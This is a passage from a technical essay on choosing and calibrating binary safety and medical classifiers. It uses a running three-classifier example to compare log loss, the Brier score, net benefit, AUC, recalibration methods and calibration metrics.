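| Total | | 0.0079 | 0.0513 | 0.1102 |

About 0.0069 of A's 0.0079 loss comes from thresholds between 0.001 and 0.999, where A always misses the same ten cases. All of B's loss comes from thresholds below 0.05 or above 0.95, because B classifies every case correctly at the thresholds in between.

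The table shows that A's lower log loss comes almost entirely from users for whom a miss is very costly, those with cost ratios between 19 and 999. Anyone in this range who took B's scores at face value would flag everything. For cost ratios between 1/19 and 19, B has the advantage, by 0.0029.

The second premise of the argument against A is that the harm of mistakes differs from the weights that log loss implies. This is true for any user with a single cost ratio, but whether such a user should prefer B depends on the ratio and on whether the user will act on B's scores without adjusting them.

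### When the choice of score cannot matter

Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for two classes is a weighted total of *R*(*c*), the cost of a classifier's mistakes at threshold *c*, with no negative weights. So if one classifier's *R*(*c*) is no higher than another's at every threshold, its average loss is no higher under any proper scoring rule.

B and C are such a pair. They cost the same at thresholds below 0.05 and above 0.95, and between those values C has 200 false alarms while B has none, so a developer can choose B over C without knowing the cost ratio or debating scoring rules. A and C are nearly such a pair, because C has a lower cost than A only in a tiny range of thresholds just above 0.001. A and B are not, because B has a lower cost between 0.05 and 0.95 and A has a lower cost over most of the remaining range.

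Plotting each classifier's cost against the threshold shows whether the better choice depends on the threshold. Statisticians call this plot a Murphy diagram, and Schneider and colleagues mention it as an alternative to choosing weights in advance. If the curves do not cross, the classifier with the lower curve is the better choice for users who act on the scores without adjusting them.

### The dispute over log loss's weights

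Flores and colleagues think log loss's emphasis on extreme cost ratios may be desirable when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because it makes the measure more sensitive to tail risks. They suggest the Brier score for tasks with moderate trade-offs and log loss for tasks where extreme trade-offs are common.

Schneider and colleagues call log loss's weighting "pathological". They interpret the weights as a prior, a belief about which cost ratios users are likely to have. Log loss's weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of error costs almost nothing and users hardly need a classifier, since they can flag everything or nothing. They also use the word for the Brier score, because its even weights reflect no belief about costs, and for accuracy, because it puts all the weight on a single ratio.

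In the running example, the most extreme cost ratios don't affect the ranking, because above a ratio of 999 all three classifiers flag everything, which adds the same 0.0010 to each one's loss. But the objection would apply if A's ten misses had scores of 10⁻²², which is about where B's log loss becomes lower than A's. Almost three quarters of the loss on each miss would then come from cost ratios above a million. Log loss would rank B first, but mostly because of cost ratios that may not apply to any user.

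The unit of cost also affects how extreme the weights look. If a miss costs 1 − *c* and a false alarm costs *c*, log loss's weight grows as *c* approaches 0 or 1. If a miss always costs 1 and a false alarm costs 1/*r*, a result in Flores and colleagues' appendix implies that the weight becomes 1/*c*, which grows only toward high cost ratios. This second scale is a natural choice for a task such as cancer screening, where the harm of a miss is roughly fixed and people disagree about the burden of treatment. Log loss then emphasizes only the users who most want to avoid misses, which makes the weighting easier to defend, although it still has no upper limit.

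*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a different justification for log loss, based on betting. Suppose a bettor at even odds splits all their money between the two outcomes on every case, in proportion to the score. With $100 and a score of 0.8, the bettor ends up with $160 if the event happens and $40 if it doesn't. The logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows on average by a constant minus the log loss, so betting with the scores that have lower log loss makes more money in the long run. Over the 10,000 cases, a bettor using A's scores would end up with about 10¹⁸⁸ times as much money as one using B's.

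This is a strong reason to bet using A, but it has little to do with safety. A bettor's gains and losses multiply, and a more confident score means a larger stake, whereas the harm from missed tumors adds up across patients. A missed tumor does the same damage whether its score was 0.04 or 0.001.

### Net benefit and the criticism of the Brier score

Medical researchers often avoid averaging over cost ratios by reporting net benefit at a chosen threshold. If *N* is the number of cases,

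net benefit = (dangerous cases flagged − false alarms / *r*) / *N*,

where *r* is the cost ratio that the threshold implies. The result is the number of correctly flagged dangerous cases per case tested, after a deduction for false alarms.

At a threshold of 10%, where the cost ratio is 9, ADNEX makes 414 correct flags and 164 false alarms, so its net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Giving every woman the advanced operation has a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to finding one to two more malignant tumors per 100 women with no extra false alarms.

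In the running example, the net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.0100 for B, 0.0090 for A and 0.0078 for C. At 1%, A's net benefit is still 0.0090, but B and C fall to zero because they flag everything and the false alarms exactly cancel the benefit. A plot of net benefit over a range of thresholds, which medical researchers call a decision curve, would show this sudden drop.

For one threshold and one set of cases, net benefit and expected cost always rank classifiers in the same order. Ferrer still prefers normalized expected cost because its value immediately shows whether a system is better than one that ignores its input. The highest possible net benefit in the example is 0.01, so a value of 0.009 is close to the maximum even though it sounds negligible.

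Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score is a poor guide to clinical usefulness because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. They supported this with a simulation, which Flores and colleagues repeated with a million samples. About a fifth of the simulated patients had the disease. Four of the eight tests illustrate the problem:

| Test | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score restricted to 5–20% |
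|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Flags everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The highly specific test, which rarely raises false alarms but misses more patients, has the best Brier score of all eight. However, it ranks only sixth in net benefit at a 5% threshold, where a miss counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The highly sensitive test has the second-worst Brier score but the highest net benefit at that threshold.

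### Scores for a plausible range of costs

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but propose keeping the Brier score and averaging only over plausible thresholds. The highly sensitive test ranks first on this restricted score, shown in the last column of the table. The score differs noticeably from net benefit at a 5% threshold only for the test that flags everyone. This difference is reasonable because the range includes thresholds near 20%, where flagging everyone has no net benefit.

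The average cost over thresholds from *a* to *b* takes three steps to calculate. The first is to replace every score below *a* with *a* and every score above *b* with *b*. The second is to compute the Brier score and subtract the Brier score that a perfect classifier would get after the same replacement. The third is to divide the difference by 2(*b* − *a*). The same method works for log loss with a different divisor. The restricted scoring rules are still proper, but not strictly proper, because a forecaster whose true probability is below *a* loses nothing by reporting any other value below *a*. No user with a threshold in the range would act differently.

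Flores and colleagues applied this method to models that predict a woman's risk of breast cancer, which doctors use to decide whether to prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines have recommended treatment above a risk of 1.66% or 3%, and the literature often cites 2%. These thresholds imply cost ratios between about 32 and 59. They compared two logistic regression models and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One version of XGBoost used an internal threshold of 2% in training.

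| Model | Log loss | Brier score | Log loss restricted to 1.66–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression, with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost trained for a 2% threshold | 0.193 | 0.0415 | 0.0123 |

The last model has by far the worst log loss, yet in the range that matters for treatment its loss is about 20% lower than the others'. In this real case, the cost of mistakes makes the classifier with higher loss the better choice. Flores and colleagues report that the result holds under moderate changes to the range, but they give no confidence intervals. The model did better in this range because its developers trained it for the thresholds that doctors use. B has no such advantage at high cost ratios.

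Schneider and colleagues propose a more general version called prior-weighted utility metrics. The evaluator chooses a type of decision and a probability distribution over its costs, then averages the cost of a model's decisions over that distribution. For yes-or-no decisions, they use a distribution of thresholds that peaks at 0.1. The middle 90% of this distribution covers thresholds from 0.033 to 0.364, which correspond to cost ratios from about 29 down to 1.7.

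The two groups disagree about how much to ask of experts. Flores and colleagues argue that clinicians can say which thresholds are clearly too low or too high but cannot easily say how spread out a distribution should be. Schneider and colleagues suggest starting from a typical cost ratio, choosing the spread based on how confident the evaluator is in that ratio, and then checking whether the extremes look plausible.

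For A, B and C, either method can give either answer. The table shows the average cost for 10,000 cases, with a false alarm costing *c* and a miss 1 − *c*:

| Thresholds considered | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 40%, equally weighted | 7.8 | 0 | 45 |
| 4% to 40%, equally weighted | 7.8 | 12.4 | 56 |
| 1% to 10%, equally weighted | 9.5 | 132 | 140 |
| Schneider and colleagues' distribution | 8.3 | 32 | 65 |

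B is clearly the best classifier over the first range, which clinicians considered reasonable for ADNEX. Lowering the bottom of that range from 5% to 4% puts A ahead. A also does better than B under Schneider and colleagues' distribution, even though 90% of that distribution lies above 0.05, where B makes no mistakes. In the remaining 10%, B's 9,900 false alarms outweigh its advantage elsewhere. The ranking under this distribution is A, B, C, the same as with ordinary log loss.

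Replacing log loss with a measure that reflects realistic costs is therefore not enough to reject A. If even a small share of the plausible cost ratios are above 19, rejecting A also requires dealing with B's misleading scores.

### How well different measures track costs

Schneider and colleagues call a measure decision-aligned if, for some set of weights, it always ranks models by their weighted cost, including ties. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy all meet this condition for yes-or-no decisions, even if their weights are unrealistic.

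Expected calibration error is not decision-aligned for any choice of weights. This popular measure sorts cases into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with its share of dangerous cases, and averages the gaps. Raising one case's score reduces the gap if the bin's average was too low and increases it if the average was too high, whether or not that case is dangerous. But when each decision has its own separate cost, whether a change to one prediction improves a decision-aligned measure must not depend on the other predictions.

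In the running example, the baseline that gives every case a score of 0.01 has an expected calibration error of zero, because 1% of the cases are dangerous. B's is 0.05. Yet at a cost ratio of 10, the baseline misses all 100 dangerous cases, for a cost of 1,000, while B makes no mistakes.

To see how much this matters in practice, Schneider and colleagues trained ten types of model, from logistic regression to Transformers, on each of five public two-class datasets. They divided each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Each time, they ranked the models by every measure and by the actual cost of their decisions at thresholds drawn from the distribution that peaks at 0.1. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A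 value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree, not 80% as they state.

These are the median correlations with the ranking by cost:

| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
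| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The prior-weighted metric comes first on every dataset, but it had a large advantage because the thresholds for the costs came from the same distribution as its weights. Log loss is only 0.07 to 0.15 behind, or roughly four to eight pairs in every hundred. Log loss also does at least as well as the Brier score on four of the five datasets, which gives some support to Flores and colleagues' view that its weights suit tasks where misses are the costlier error. Expected calibration error has a positive correlation on every dataset, but it is the weakest of the five metrics on most of them.

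A fairer test changes the costs but keeps the metric the same. When Schneider and colleagues moved the peak of the cost distribution from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.9, the prior-weighted metric lost some correlation but remained among the best. Accuracy did better as a metric when the peak was at 0.5, as the theory predicts.

Schneider and colleagues also tested three applications with real financial payoffs. In the first, a wind farm has to decide a day ahead how much electricity to sell, and may earn more by not bidding when its forecast is uncertain. The models were trained on Belgian data from June to November 2024 and tested on prices and output from December. Because these models predict quantities, the study used two prior-weighted metrics designed for that kind of forecast. Each had a median correlation of only 0.16 with the ranking by profit, which means the two rankings agreed on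 about 58% of pairs. The 90% ranges, from −0.16 to 0.38 and from −0.11 to 0.42, both include zero. Log loss had a median correlation of −0.16 and expected calibration error −0.24, also with ranges that include zero. Schneider and colleagues describe their metrics as the strongest and most stable in this case, which is true of the medians, but the evidence is too weak to show that any of the measures would help the wind farm choose a model.

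The results for lending were better. In the second application, a bank decides whether to approve credit. The cost of each mistake depends on the customer's credit line and the profit at stake, so each customer has a different best threshold. The prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions had the strongest correlation with the bank's costs, even though the thresholds in one of the two datasets were very different from the metric's assumed thresholds. In the third application, an investor with a fixed budget chooses among risky loans, and the metric designed for choosing a few items from a large pool came second.

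### When capacity is limited

The investor's problem differs from the others because choosing one loan leaves less money for the rest. A hospital with a fixed number of intensive care beds faces the same kind of limit, as does a safety team that can investigate only *K* cases. Flores and colleagues show that the cost ratio then has no effect on the ranking of classifiers. If every classifier must flag exactly *K* cases, each additional dangerous case among them means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the best classifier is the one with the most dangerous cases in its top *K*.

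Whether A or C is better depends on how many cases the team can investigate. If it can investigate 100, A finds about 90 of the 100 dangerous cases, but C finds only about 33 on average, because it gives the same score to all 100 dangerous cases and 200 harmless ones. C overtakes A at a capacity of about 271. At 300, C finds all 100 dangerous cases, while A finds the 90 it recognizes and probably none of the other ten, because the remaining 210 cases are chosen arbitrarily from the 9,910 with a score of 0.001. B finds every dangerous case at a capacity of 100 or more. These results depend only on the order of the scores, not on whether the scores are calibrated.

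When the capacity is uncertain, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for B, 0.99 for C and 0.95 for A, which is the order someone worried about misses would want.

AUC is also common where capacity is not an issue. In Flores and colleagues' survey of conference papers, it was the most common measure at CHIL, a conference on health and machine learning. There it appeared in 78.8% of the papers with binary classifiers, while accuracy appeared in 33.6%. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers across the survey. One language model identified the papers, a second, stronger one checked them, and the researchers checked a few by hand. The second model's answers suggested that in most of these papers each decision was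 independent of the others, so limited capacity was not a reason to use AUC.

In 2009, the statistician David Hand identified a weakness in using AUC for independent decisions. A calibrated model's AUC depends on its average cost over thresholds drawn from its own scores. About 99% of A's scores are 0.001, so its AUC reflects almost entirely the costs of users for whom a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The AUC of a calibrated model with different scores would reflect different cost ratios, even if both models were meant for the same users.

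## Calibration and the part of a high loss that can be repaired

B does badly at high cost ratios because its low scores are too high, which recalibration can correct. Recalibration cannot separate A's ten misses from the 9,900 harmless cases that have the same score. Average log loss combines both problems, so comparing A's 0.0079 with B's 0.0513 is not yet fair.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

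To separate the two faults, group the test cases by score. Take a group in which every case has the score *s* and a share *f* of the cases is dangerous. The average log loss in the group is

−*f* ln(*s*) − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *s*).

This is lowest when *s* equals *f*. The loss that remains at that point is the group's refinement loss,

−*f* ln(*f*) − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *f*),

and the rest is its calibration loss,

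*f* ln(*f*/*s*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*)).

Calibration loss is zero when the score matches the observed frequency and positive otherwise. Refinement loss is zero when all the cases in the group belong to the same class, and highest when half of them are dangerous. Averaged over all cases, the two parts add up to the classifier's log loss.

C has two groups. Its 300 high-scoring cases have a score of 0.95, but only 100 of them are dangerous, so *f* is one third. Their total loss is 604, of which 191 is refinement loss and 413 is calibration loss. The other 9,700 cases are all harmless, so their total loss of 498 is entirely calibration loss. The same calculation for all three classifiers gives:

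| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0513 | 0.1102 |
| Calibration loss | 0.00001 | 0.0513 | 0.0911 |
| Refinement loss | 0.0079 | 0 | 0.0191 |

Recalibration can remove all of B's loss and 83% of C's, but almost none of A's. Ten of A's 9,910 low-scoring cases are dangerous, a frequency of 0.00101, and the score A gives all 9,910 is already close to that, at 0.001.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that refinement loss is the lowest average loss that any function of the scores can reach. A developer can therefore estimate both parts of a classifier's loss by recalibrating it and measuring how far the loss falls. But careless recalibration can raise the refinement loss by giving the same new score to cases that had different scores. For example, replacing every score with 0.01 would calibrate any of the three classifiers,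 but it would also turn it into the baseline that ignores its input, with a loss of 0.056.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates refinement loss into the part caused by discarding information in the inputs and the part caused by uncertainty that remains even with all the inputs. In the paper's example, two kinds of case are equally common, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with a 10% chance, and a model gives both a score of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated and has a log loss of 0.693. Of this, 0.368 comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds of case, and even the best model would still have the remaining 0.325.

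If A and B use the same inputs, all of A's refinement loss on the test set is avoidable, because B separates the same cases perfectly. Retraining A might remove this loss, but recalibration cannot, because it uses only A's scores.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest common method of recalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommended for neural networks. With two classes it has four steps:

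1. Run the finished classifier on labeled cases that it did not see in training.
2. Convert each score to log odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)).
3. Divide all the log odds by the same number *T*, the temperature, and convert the results back to probabilities.
4. Choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on these cases.

A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score toward 0 or 1. Neither changes the order of the scores or any prediction at a threshold of 0.5.

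All of A's predictions have a confidence of 0.999 and 99.9% of them are right, so its best temperature is 1, which changes nothing. B is always right, so lowering the temperature always reduces its loss. A temperature of 0.5 raises B's confidence from 0.95 to 0.997 and cuts its loss to 0.0028, and the loss approaches zero as the temperature does.

C shows the weakness of temperature scaling. Since 98% of its predictions are right, the best temperature is 0.76, which raises its confidence from 0.95 to 0.98. That improves the 9,700 low scores but makes the 300 high ones worse, because only a third of those cases are dangerous. The loss falls from 0.1102 to 0.0980, still far above the 0.0191 that perfect calibration would give.

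An older method, Platt scaling, adds a second number that shifts all the log odds up or down. With both numbers, we can bring C's two scores as close as we like to 0 and one third, and its loss as close as we like to 0.0191. In Berta and colleagues' mathematical model of classification, temperature scaling also needs an added shift when one class is rarer than the other.

Real classifiers can have C's problem. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tests models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Some combine many decision trees and give extra weight to the rarer class in training, which produces a score distribution with two peaks. Temperature scaling did not correct these models' scores. Developers of safety classifiers often use the same kind of weighting to avoid misses, so they should not rely on temperature scaling alone.

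### Isotonic regression

In that study, isotonic regression worked best on four of the five models. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of danger. The developer sorts the held-out cases by score and marks each dangerous case 1 and each harmless case 0. Cases with the same score form one block, whose new score is the average of its marks. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next block up, the developer merges the two and takes the average of all their marks, repeating this until the averages never fall as the score rises.

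Suppose four cases with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have the marks 0, 1, 0 and 1. The marks of the second and third cases are in the wrong order, so those cases merge, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. C needs no merging, so its 9,700 low-scoring cases get a score of 0 and its 300 high-scoring cases get one third.

Isotonic regression can correct almost any pattern of errors that keeps the order of the scores, but its output is a step function, so cases with different scores can get the same probability. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of methods in 1,791 experiments, and in it a version that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than standard isotonic regression. Across the two-class benchmarks, the best methods on average were Platt scaling of the log odds and two methods with similar formulas.

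The benefit of recalibration varied widely. *CalArena* measures how often a method beats a randomly chosen competitor on the Brier score. For image classifiers, the best method won more than 80% of these comparisons, while the original scores won fewer than 20%. For older types of model on tabular data, the best method won about 60% and the original scores won about 50%, so recalibration made little difference. Some methods made the predictions worse.

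### Why recalibration needs separate data

A classifier usually does better on its training cases than on new ones. If it gets every training case right, recalibration on those cases would push all its scores toward 0 or 1, no matter how often it is wrong on new cases. Developers therefore recalibrate on labeled cases kept out of training, and should test the result on cases used for neither step.

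When dangerous cases are rare, the held-out set can be too small for recalibration. Suppose a developer recalibrates A on 1,000 cases drawn at random from the 10,000. The sample has about a one in three chance of containing none of A's ten misses. In that event, isotonic regression would give all of A's low-scoring cases a score of 0. Every later miss would have an infinite log loss, and no user would flag those cases, whatever their cost ratio.

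The zeros that B and C get from recalibration have the same problem, because thousands of harmless cases in a row do not prove that the next one is harmless. One precaution is to add one imaginary dangerous case and one imaginary harmless case to each group. B's 9,900 low-scoring cases then get a score of about 0.0001, and its average loss rises from 0 to only 0.0002.

Setting cases aside for recalibration also leaves fewer dangerous cases to train on. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) propose learning the correction during training, from the training data, with the part of the network that acts as the correction learning more slowly than the rest. On three image datasets, this generally matched or beat recalibration on separate data. A developer would still need unseen cases to check the result.

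### What recalibrated A, B and C cost

With recalibrated scores, each user can safely apply the best threshold for their cost ratio, 1/(1 + *r*). The following are total costs over the 10,000 test cases, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing *r*:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
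| 20 | 0.048 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 9,900 | 0 | 200 |

Before recalibration, B and C both had a cost of 9,900 at a ratio of 100. After recalibration, B's cost is zero at every ratio. A's cost is 10*r* until *r* reaches 990. Above that, flagging everything has a lower cost, so A's cost stays at 9,900. C has a lower cost than A at every ratio above 20.

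The threshold has to change along with the scores. After recalibration, C's highest score is one third, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and misses all 100 dangerous cases. Flagging nothing is the best choice when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, but someone who recalibrated C and kept the old threshold would no longer have a reason to choose it.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that when recalibration keeps the order of the scores, any threshold on the new scores flags the same cases as some threshold on the old ones. B was already perfect at its original threshold of 0.5. Recalibration does, however, provide a reliable way to find the right threshold for a given cost ratio.

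B has a higher raw loss than A, but its loss after recalibration is lower, and so is its cost at every ratio. Preferring B therefore requires only comparing losses after recalibration instead of before, not accepting a higher loss. C is the real test of whether a classifier with a higher loss can be the better choice, because its recalibrated loss is still more than twice A's.

The integral that expresses log loss as a total over cost ratios explains how C can have the higher loss and still be the better choice for many users:

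| Cost ratios | Recalibrated loss of A | Recalibrated loss of C |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 0.0030 | 0.0181 |
| Above 20 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.0079 | 0.0191 |

C's disadvantage comes entirely from cost ratios below 20. More than half of its loss comes from ratios below 2, where users would rather miss all 100 dangerous cases than accept 200 false alarms. A developer of a safety system who is sure that a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm can ignore the loss from all ratios below 20.

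### Networks that improve while their loss gets worse

Raw log loss can be misleading in the same way for real networks. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping training at the lowest log loss would have kept a less accurate network.

Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies almost all its training images correctly. After that, it can reduce its training loss only by becoming more confident. This also makes it more confident on new images, including those it gets wrong.

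In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) traced this in a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes. After 150 passes through the training data, the average log loss on test images started to rise. The loss on correctly classified images was still falling, so the whole increase came from misclassified images, on which the network was growing more confident.

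Mukhoti and colleagues proposed training on focal loss instead. If *p* is the probability given to the true class, focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where developers choose γ. With γ = 2, a case with *p* = 0.95 counts for only 0.25% of its log loss, while a case with *p* = 0.001 counts for 99.8%. Easy cases then contribute almost nothing, and the running example comes out differently:

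| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0513 | 0.1102 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.0069 | 0.0001 | 0.0542 |

Focal loss ranks B ahead of A without any recalibration, though C stays last because of its false alarms. However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so it is better suited to training classifiers than to comparing finished ones. Its calibration advantage may also disappear after recalibration. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it.

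Berta and colleagues keep the usual training loss but change the rule for when to stop training. Calibration loss and refinement loss usually reach their lowest points at different times, so the version of a network with the lowest total loss is a compromise between the two. Since recalibration can reduce calibration loss afterwards, they recommend keeping the version with the lowest refinement loss. In practice, this means applying temperature scaling to each saved version and comparing the remaining losses.

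In one study, researchers trained two types of network ten times each on three sets of images. Recalibrating the version with the lowest raw loss lowered the test loss considerably, and choosing the version by recalibrated loss instead lowered it further. Choosing by accuracy gave less consistent results. The researchers also tested three types of model on 196 tabular datasets. Choosing by recalibrated loss helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results on small or easy datasets were noisy and unclear.

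This is good evidence for comparing classifiers by recalibrated loss, though the improvement is in average loss and may not reduce the number of misses. The method would choose B over A, and A over C.

### Expected calibration error

Good calibration does not make a classifier safe either. Its usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between scores and observed frequencies over bins of cases with similar scores. If a bin has *n* of the *N* cases, an average score of *s* and a share *f* of dangerous cases, then

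expected calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) |*f* − *s*|.

Guo and colleagues use a version for any number of classes, which compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The two versions can give different values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error based on scores | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Error based on confidence | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Dangerous cases missed at threshold 0.5 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

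A is the best calibrated of the three by either version, and the only one that misses dangerous cases. It gives 9,910 cases a score of 0.001, which implies that about ten of them are dangerous. Ten are, but the score doesn't help identify them because all 9,910 cases share it.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin instead of the average gap, so that a large bin can't mask a badly calibrated small one. The change makes no difference to A, whose largest gap is 0.001, because its misses are in a bin that is calibrated as a whole.

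Expected calibration error is also hard to measure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that it tends to fall as the number of test cases grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. It also depends on the choice of bins. In *CalArena*, methods that replace scores with bin averages did well on expected calibration error but often had a worse Brier score than the original model, so a developer who checked only expected calibration error could make the predictions worse without noticing.

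### Calibration within classes and subgroups

Calculating the error separately for each true class can expose A's misses. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) did this for models that predict 25 medical conditions in intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The overall calibration error was low, but the models were severely miscalibrated on individual conditions and especially overconfident on the rare ones. Temperature scaling reduced one model's overall error by only about 5%.

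A's confidence on dangerous cases is 0.999, but it gets 90% of them right, so its error on them is 0.099. On harmless cases its error is 0.001. The large error on dangerous cases reveals a problem, but calling it miscalibration is misleading. The baseline that gives every case a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, yet its error on dangerous cases is 0.99, because it calls them all harmless with a confidence of 0.99. Any calibrated classifier that cannot fully separate the classes will have some error of this kind. For rare conditions, the measure therefore mixes bad probabilities with a failure to recognize the condition, and recalibration can fix only the bad probabilities.

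Subgroups that the developer can identify before knowing the true class are more useful. Suppose 200 of A's 9,910 low-scoring cases come from an old scanner, and all ten misses are among them. Then 5% of the cases in this subgroup are dangerous, which is fifty times the score A gives them. Recalibrating A separately for each scanner would raise those 200 scores to 0.05 and lower the other 9,710 to zero. A's loss would fall to 0.0040, and users with a cost ratio above 19 would flag the 200 cases, catching all ten dangerous ones and raising 190 false alarms. A's total cost would then be lower than C's at every cost ratio.

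So the premise that recalibration cannot deal with A's errors fails if the developer knows something else about the cases that distinguishes the misses. Before rejecting a classifier like A, it makes sense to check whether its misses have something in common.

The common feature may be one that nobody thought to record. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched automatically for such subgroups in the answers of 12 language models on four datasets. For each question, they subtracted the model's probability from the outcome, which was 1 or 0. They then trained a small network to place questions with similar errors close together, and averaged the errors of neighboring questions. These averages show where a model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, even when the two kinds of error cancel out in the overall figure.

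Of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, 18 had a region where the calibration error was at least 0.06 higher than overall. In those 18, the worst region contained 41% of the test questions on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often worsened calibration on questions where the model was already well calibrated. A correction based on the regions improved the badly calibrated ones without harming the others. However, regions that large are much easier to find than A's ten misses among 9,910 cases, and averaging over neighbors needs enough examples of each kind of failure.

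### Calibration near the threshold

A model can support the best decisions at a single threshold *c* without being well calibrated everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that it is enough for cases that score above *c* to have more than a *c* chance of being dangerous, and for cases below it to have less. If a doctor offers treatment to everyone with a risk above 2%, a patient who scores 30% gets the same offer whether the real risk is 30% or 40%.

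A wrong score leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between the score and the true frequency. B's low scores are 0.05 and should be 0, so they cause mistakes only at thresholds below 0.05. C's high scores are 0.95 and should be one third, so they cause mistakes only at thresholds between one third and 0.95. A cost ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 0.091, which is in neither range, so recalibrating B and C would not change the user's decisions.

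*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on this idea, the cutoff calibration error. For any range of scores, consider the absolute difference between the number of dangerous cases in the range and the sum of the scores of all cases in the range, divided by the total number of cases in the dataset. The cutoff calibration error is the largest such value over all ranges. It is 0.00002 for A, 0.0495 for B and 0.067 for C. Unlike expected calibration error, it can be estimated reliably from a limited number of cases.

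They proved that a low cutoff calibration error guarantees good decisions in a limited sense. Suppose a false alarm has weight *c* and a miss has weight 1 − *c*. The average weighted error from using the raw scores is then higher than that from the best recalibration that keeps their order, by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. For A, the difference adds up to less than 0.4 over all 10,000 cases. But the guarantee compares A only with a recalibrated A, which misses the same ten cases unless the user flags everything.

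They also proved that isotonic regression keeps the cutoff calibration error low when there is enough data, whereas Platt scaling can fail to even with unlimited data. Platt scaling's good results in *CalArena* are consistent with this because they are averages over typical datasets. For a safety system with a known threshold, a developer could try both methods and check the calibration near that threshold.

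If the frequency of danger may change after deployment, calibration has to hold over a wider range. Suppose the frequency falls from one case in 100 to one in 1,000, while C's error rates within each class stay the same. The share of its high-scoring cases that are dangerous would then fall from one third to 4.7%. At a cost ratio of 10, the best decision would change from flagging those cases to passing them.

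If the developer knows the new frequency, the correction is simple. The odds of danger in the whole population have fallen from 1:99 to 1:999, a factor of about ten. Dividing the 1:2 odds for C's high-scoring cases by the same factor gives about 1:20, which is the 4.7%. Flores, Smith and colleagues use this adjustment for medical models. It assumes that dangerous cases have become rarer but that the classifier still scores dangerous and harmless cases as it did before.

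### Calibration of newer models

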